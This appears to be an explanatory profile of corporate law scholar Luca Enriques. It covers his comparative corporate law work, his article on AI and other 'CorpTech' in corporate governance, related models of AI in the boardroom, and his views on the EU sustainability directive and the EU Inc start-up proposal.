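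The German case followed Vodafone's hostile takeover of Mannesmann. Mannesmann's supervisory board gave the chief executive a bonus of about $20 million for pushing up the price Vodafone paid. His contract did not require the bonus. Prosecutors charged Josef Ackermann, who sat on that board and headed Deutsche Bank, along with two of his colleagues. In 2005 Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that Ackermann might be guilty of criminal breach of trust.

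The comparison is imperfect because Disney had promised the money in advance and Mannesmann had not. But Armour and colleagues think it nearly inconceivable that a Delaware court would have held Ackermann liable even in a civil suit. Vodafone, which by then owned 98.66% of Mannesmann, had approved the bonus. Other shareholders therefore bore only about $270,000 of the $20 million, so it is difficult to see whom the prosecution was protecting. Most German commentators thought the ruling wrong, and the lower court eventually dropped the case. The ruling mainly led many German companies to add clauses to directors' contracts allowing such bonuses.

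The two systems have moved closer together since then. American shareholders now have their advisory vote, and German pay has risen. Armour and colleagues attribute the rise partly to global competition for executives and partly to the compulsory disclosure of each director's pay, even though disclosure should also restrain pay.

### What the critics said, and what changed

David Skeel reviewed the first edition at length in "Corporate Anatomy Lessons" (*Yale Law Journal*, 2004). He admired the book and expected it to set the terms of debate for the next decade. His complaints included its lack of attention to insolvency law and developing countries.

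The second edition thanked him by name but only partly addressed these objections. Its chapter on creditors discusses companies in distress and has a short section on bankruptcy law, but insolvency has never had its own chapter. The subject now has a separate book, *The Anatomy of Corporate Insolvency Law* (2024). A reviewer on bobwessels.nl welcomed its attempt to look beyond any single national system, and cited *The Anatomy of Corporate Law* as an earlier example of interest in foundations.

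In a review of the second edition, also titled *The Anatomy of Corporate Law*, Payne (2010) repeated the point about developing countries. The third edition went a small way towards addressing this by adding Brazil. Payne also recalled that Armour, as a reviewer, had criticised the first edition's treatment of disclosure. The second edition's framework chapter, which Armour helped to write, has a section on disclosure.

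The 2017 edition also widened the book's coverage to include the new rules that followed the 2008 financial crisis, the growing role of institutional investors, and the use of company law to protect people who have no contract with the company, as Enriques and three co-authors wrote in their announcement on Oxford Law Blogs, *The Anatomy of Corporate Law* (2017). People without a contract fit awkwardly into the book's framework, which had defined its third agency problem by the parties a company contracts with.

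A more basic doubt about the functional method is that it may attribute to laws a purpose they do not serve. A rule can exist because it solves a problem or because a powerful group wants it. Legal capital is a good test of the method. The Anatomy of Corporate Law lists it as a rule that protects creditors, while Enriques and Macey had attributed its survival to the groups that gained from it.

Armour and colleagues accept part of this objection. They write that their account cannot explain differences that come from domestic politics or interest groups, but they expect inefficient rules to face economic pressure for reform "in time". That prediction is almost impossible to refute because it has no date, and the EU's legal capital rules have lasted for decades. Armour and colleagues also take no side on whether national laws are converging, a question on which they disagree among themselves.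 Enriques has continued to reason from agency problems, including in his 2020 article with Dirk Zetzsche on AI and other technologies inside companies.

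## Where has he worked since Consob, and on what?

After resigning from Consob, Enriques spent 2012–2013 at Harvard Law School as Nomura Visiting Professor of International Financial Systems. His CV lists two courses there, on comparative corporate governance and European securities regulation. He then spent one academic year as full professor of business law at LUISS Guido Carli, a private university in Rome where he had taught a course during his last year as a commissioner.

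In March 2014 Oxford elected him to the Allen & Overy Professorship of Corporate Law. Later pages leave out the law firm's name and call the chair the Professorship of Corporate Law. He succeeded Paul Davies, one of his co-authors on *The Anatomy of Corporate Law*. The Oxford Faculty of Law's announcement, *Luca Enriques elected to the Allen & Overy Professorship of Corporate Law*, called him one of the world's most widely cited corporate law scholars and mentioned his membership of two European Commission expert groups, on auditors' liability and on the future of EU company law. He directed Oxford's master's programme in law and finance for five years.

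He held the chair until early 2025, although one Bocconi profile gives 2024 as the end date. He had been a visiting professor at Bocconi, in Milan, since 2023, and became a full professor there in 2025. Bocconi had awarded his doctorate, but his CV lists no teaching post there before 2023.

Throughout these moves he worked for the European Corporate Governance Institute (ECGI), a research association that publishes working papers in law and finance. He edited its law series from 2013 to 2019 and chaired its research committee from 2019 to 2022. He has also sat on its board since 2018. The Oxford Faculty of Law reported the appointment in *Professor Luca Enriques appointed to ECGI Board*.

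### Can software replace a board?

Enriques's main work on artificial intelligence is *Corporate Technologies and the Tech Nirvana Fallacy* (2020), an article he wrote at Oxford with Dirk Zetzsche, a professor of financial law at the University of Luxembourg. It begins with a scandal at the American bank Wells Fargo, which opened some 3.5 million accounts without its customers' knowledge. Laws, market pressure and ethical standards all failed to prevent it. Enriques and Zetzsche ask whether machines would watch over a company better than people do.

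They coined the term "CorpTech" for the technologies that might do this: AI, big-data analytics, distributed ledgers and smart contracts. A distributed ledger is a record that many computers share, so that nobody can secretly alter it. A smart contract is a program that carries out an agreement automatically. CorpTech covers tools for governing a company, such as software that sets executives' pay or detects rule-breaking, but not software for sales or production.

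Several scholars had predicted that CorpTech would make boards redundant. The finance scholar David Yermack imagined companies posting their transactions on a public ledger, from which anyone could draw up the accounts at any time. Shareholders could then monitor managers themselves, and cheap electronic voting would let them decide more questions directly. Assaf Hamdani and colleagues suggested that algorithms might govern better than people on average, because they process more information and have no biases or side interests. A Hong Kong venture capital firm had already given a sort of board seat to a program called VITAL, though Enriques and Zetzsche suspected a publicity stunt.

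They called the mistake behind these predictions the "tech nirvana fallacy": comparing flawed human directors with a perfect machine, when the real alternative is a machthat flawed humans choose, supply with data and control. The name adapts a criticism by the economist Harold Demsetz, who objected to comparing real markets with an ideal alternative.

Part of their case rested on the technology's limits. A program that learns from past data inherits its faults. Developers had trained many compliance tools on the emails of about 150 people at Enron, an energy company that collapsed in a fraud and was not typical of other companies. Past data also cannot show whether a company should enter a new market or keep its chief executive. Enriques and Zetzsche thought such decisions would still need human judgement, as would ethical questions and negotiations with angry shareholders or politicians.

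Their other argument would hold even if the software worked perfectly. The client's head of information technology buys the software and usually reports to the chief executive or the finance director, so companies that sell governance software have good reason to build what managers like. Suppose a program compares a chief executive's pay of €6 million with pay at similar companies. If managers pick the sample, they can fill it with companies that pay €8 million, and the program will find the chief executive underpaid even though its calculation is correct.

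The agency problem therefore passes to whoever selects or controls the technology, and it may get worse. Experienced directors know to distrust a chief executive's presentation but may be less suspicious of a figure from a machine. Enriques and Zetzsche warned that directors could become "executives' puppets without the slightest suspicion of being manipulated".

They also doubted that shareholders would take over the monitoring. Companies need secrets to make money, which is why Apple would not publish sales figures for its watch. Index funds would still have little reason to pay for research that helps their rivals just as much. Active investors might become busier, however. They trade when their returns exceed the combined cost of information and trading. If technology cuts an investor's returns from €10 million to €7 million but cuts those costs from €8 million to €4 million, profit rises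 from €2 million to €3 million. More active investors would mean more disputes for a board to mediate.

### The remedies, and how the article has aged

Enriques and Zetzsche considered several remedies and rejected most of them:

- **Competition between suppliers** would not protect shareholders, because suppliers compete to please the managers who buy from them.
- **Official licensing** would discourage experiments, and self-learning software would keep changing after a regulator had approved it.
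- **Publishing the code** would help copycats, and outsiders could not test it properly without the company's confidential data.

They proposed instead that a committee of independent directors should oversee the technology. It would monitor negotiations with programmers, review the design of important algorithms and perhaps have a say in the pay of in-house programmers. Managers would still choose the systems, since leaving that to a committee would slow the business down. Listed companies would also have to disclose these arrangements, including whether any director understood the technology.

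This is much the same combination of independent directors and disclosure that Consob had used for related-party transactions. Enriques and Zetzsche conceded that it shares the weakness of relying heavily on the independent directors.

The article predates today's large language models; ECGI's *Are boards ready for AI* dates the working paper to June 2019. The article's predictions about technology have aged worse than its argument about conflicts of interest. Enriques and Zetzsche cited a forecast that machines would not master social intelligence for another decade or two. At the time, an assistant that could book a barber's appointment was a notable example of a machine handling a social task.

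In their argument about conflicts, they assumed that most CorpTech would be tailor-made for one company with its managers' help, and so would be easy to skew. That has changed too, as a chief executive has far less influence over the design of a general-purpose model with millions of users. But managers can still decide what to ask it, which documents to give it and which answers to show the board.

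The article left open the possibility that machines would one day control managers better than people can. Enriques and Zetzsche summarized it in *Corporate Technologies and the Fallacy of Tech Nirvana*, a post that appeared first on the Oxford Business Law Blog and then on the CLS Blue Sky Blog. They wrote that the core problems might disappear once humans handed corporate control to machines, and that by then "humans will have more pressing issues to worry about".

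AI doesn't seem to have become a regular subject for Enriques. Between May 2020 and August 2026 he wrote or co-wrote nineteen more posts for the same Columbia Law School blog, on topics including takeovers, climate disclosure, insider dealing and prediction markets. None has AI in its title.

### Two later views of AI in the boardroom

A more recent paper, Ferreira and Li's *Artificial Intelligence in the Boardroom* (2026), raises similar concerns using a different method, a mathematical model of how a chief executive's use of AI affects the board. In the model, the chief executive finds a business problem whose difficulty is a random number between 0 and 1. The chief executive's knowledge is another random number between 0 and 1, which nobody can observe. If the knowledge is at least as high as the difficulty, the chief executive can solve the problem alone. Otherwise, they can ask the board.

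Asking for help is risky for a chief executive, because it suggests low ability and makes dismissal more likely. If the board is too strict, the chief executive won't ask. Shareholders therefore do best with a fairly friendly board, even though it sometimes keeps a chief executive when it could find a better one.

Now suppose the chief executive has an AI that can solve any problem up to a difficulty of 0.8. It can solve 80% of all problems, but only 64% (0.8 squared) of those the chief executive can't solve, because those tend to be harder. It is still an attractive alternative to the board, especially since consulting it is private and almost free. Shareholders therefore have to make the board even friendlier to keep the chief executive talking to the directors.

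Dismissals then become rarer and pay falls to match. The company loses value and the chief executive is no better off. An AI that only improves the chief executive's own skills also leads to a friendlier board and lower pay, but it raises the company's value, so the overall effect could be positive or negative. Giving directors AI reduces the damage to monitoring, but reverses it only if the technology helps directors much more than it helps chief executives.

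Enriques and Zetzsche worried about managers who skew the software. In Ferreira and Li's model, the board loses power because it receives less information, even if managers don't skew the software. A technology committee would help little, because the model assumes that the company can't stop the chief executive from using AI and doesn't know when they use it. In *AI in the boardroom*, Ferreira advises adopting AI but adjusting monitoring, pay and the flow of information to directors.

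These results come from a model that uses no data on real boards. They also depend on shareholders being free to choose how independent the board is, but in practice laws and stock exchange rules limit that choice. The mechanism is plausible, but the size of its effect is unknown.

*AI and Corporate Governance*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, is more hopeful. It argues that boards have always had too little information and too little time, and that AI could ease both problems. Directors could follow the company between meetings, look further ahead and resist group opinion. Enriques and Zetzsche also expected technology to make boards more effective, provided that the board controls it. The argument for AI is much weaker if managers choose what information the directors' AI receives.

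### A European directive in American courts

His most recent prize was for work on how laws in one place change companies in another. The EU's Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive requires large companies to look for and address human rights abuses and environmental harm in their operations and supply chains. It applies to many American companies that do business in Europe. In 2022, soon after the Commission proposed the directive, Enriques and Matteo Gatti wrote about its likely effect on those companies.

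The two later wrote *How the EU Sustainability Due Diligence Directive Could Reshape Corporate America* with Roy Shapira of Reichman University in Israel. It won the prize for the best law working paper of 2025, according to ECGI's *2026 Working Paper Prizes* (2026). Enriques worked on the paper while he was still at Oxford.

The directive requires companies to have suitable procedures but does not guarantee results. According to the Oxford Faculty of Law's *Paper on EU/US corporate social responsibility by Professor Luca Enriques wins ECGI*, this flexibility could lead to superficial compliance but could also expose directors to more lawsuits in the United States. Under Delaware law, shareholders can sue directors who knowingly fail to oversee the company's legal compliance.

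Suppose an American clothing company learns that children work in a supplier's factory, and its board does nothing. Without the directive, this might be a scandal but break no law that binds the company. With it, the board may be ignoring a legal duty, which gives shareholders a stronger case. American law gives shareholders a reason to enforce the duty that European law creates, so the two together could do more than either alone.

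These lawsuits are hard to win, however. Shareholders must usually show bad faith, and the Disney case shows how much Delaware courts forgive. A board that hires consultants and files their reports may be safe even if little changes at the factory. The threat of a lawsuit can still affect behaviour, but it is hard to know how much.

In December 2025, EU lawmakers also agreed to delay the directive until 2029 and limit it to the very largest companies. The mechanism could still work, but it will affect fewer American boards.

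### Venture capital and EU Inc

Enriques's other recent European project concerns start-ups. Founders know far more about their companies than the venture capital funds that invest in them, so the funds protect themselves with detailed contracts.

Suppose a fund pays €5 million for a quarter of a company, which then sells for only €8 million. With ordinary shares, the fund would get €2 million and the other shareholders €6 million. American contracts often let the fund take its €5 million back first, which leaves €3 million for the others. The founders then have less to gain from a quick sale that loses the investors' money.

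Enriques has studied these contracts with Casimiro Nigro of the University of Leeds and Tobias Tröger of Goethe University Frankfurt. In *The EU Inc* (2026), they report that company law in Germany and Italy stops investors and founders from copying the American arrangements or finding equivalents. They argue that this makes some deals worse and pushes some start-ups towards foreign law. In a "Delaware flip", for example, a European start-up puts itself under an American parent company.

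Enriques and colleagues cite two earlier studies that give reason to doubt their argument. A 2007 study by Kaplan, Martel and Strömberg found few legal obstacles to using American terms abroad, and a 2000 study by Jeng and Wells found no direct link between the quality of a country's corporate law and its venture capital activity. Enriques and colleagues also concede that investors, talent and the chance to sell a company later matter far more than corporate law. They claim only that the law matters at the margin. Since a handful of companies earn most of the industry's profits, losing even a few could be expensive. Their claim is reasonable but hard to test, because a few missing companies will barely show up in national statistics.

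The Commission's proposal for EU Inc, published on 18 March 2026, was supposed to help. It would abolish minimum capital for companies that choose the new form, which Enriques had wanted since 2001. It would also allow shares without a face value and make it easier to pay employees in shares. Enriques and colleagues welcomed these changes but found a catch in many of the others:

| Subject | What the Commission proposed | The catch |
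|---|---|---|
| Registration | Within 48 hours, for at most €100 | Only for companies that use standard EU articles, which the Commission has yet to write |
| Notaries | No notary for issuing or transferring shares | Notaries may still control the formation of companies with their own articles, at their usual fees |
| Early finance | General permission for instruments that convert into shares | The preamble names two American templates, so courts may be wary of anything else |
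| Insolvency | A simplified procedure | Only for "innovative startups", so someone must define them |
| Missing rules | One company form for the whole EU | National law fills the gaps, which produces 27 versions |

The entry on missing rules is the most serious. A foreign investor would still need a lawyer in each country to find out what the contract means there, so faster online registration would solve the wrong problem. The record since 2006 supports Enriques and Gatti's doubts about optional European company forms. The Commission proposed two other forms for private companies, in 2008 and 2014, and withdrew both.

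Enriques and colleagues blame much of the trouble on the decision to let every company use EU Inc. Established businesses wanted a cheap form for their subsidiaries, and their lobbying helped to preserve national exceptions. By contrast, the Jacques Delors Centre, a think tank in Berlin, recommends in *Regime change instead of business as usual* that the regime be open to all companies.

Enriques and colleagues also oppose a legal test for innovative companies, because it would cause endless litigation. They would write the rules to suit start-ups and let other companies lose interest. It is unclear how this would have kept the lobbyists away, since any company could still use the form and so would have a reason to influence its rules.

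A broader objection is that a modest reform is better than none. *Strengthening EU Inc*, from the Italian research organisation AREL, argues that the criticisms justify targeted amendments but not abandoning or weakening the proposal. In June 2026 Enriques and colleagues rejected the charge that they were holding out for a perfect reform at the expense of a good one. They thought Europe needed more than a small improvement, and that a weak EU Inc would not change where ambitious start-ups went.

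Enriques, too, tried at first to improve the EU Inc proposal. In July, *Making EU Inc. Fit for Venture Capital* (Enriques and Nigro, 2026) proposed amendments to give founders and investors more contractual freedom and legal certainty. He and his co-authors called for the proposal's withdrawal only in November, after national governments had made their own changes. EU Inc is not yet law, so European start-ups still have to choose among national company forms.
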